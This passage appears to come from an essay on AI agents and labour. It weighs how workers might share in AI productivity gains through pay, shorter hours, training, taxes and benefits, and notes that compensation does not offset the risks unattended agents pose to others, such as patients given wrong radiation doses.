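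Workers would have to bargain for a similar share of the gains from AI, because the Danish pay records suggest that those gains don't reach them automatically. A company could share more through pay, shorter hours or training. Shorter hours would also keep the company from immediately raising targets to fill the time that agents save.

A firm that shares its gains with workers has higher costs than a rival that keeps them or passes them on to customers, so it too can be undercut. Taxes and public benefits avoid this problem within a country because all firms contribute. They would also reach freelancers, and better unemployment benefits would make it easier to turn down a job that leaves no time for checking.

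Paying workers works best for losses they would accept money for, such as a duller job or a lower rank. It doesn't restore a dosimetrist's judgement or help a patient who receives the wrong dose. Where unattended agents put other people at risk, paying workers to accept the agents doesn't reduce that risk.
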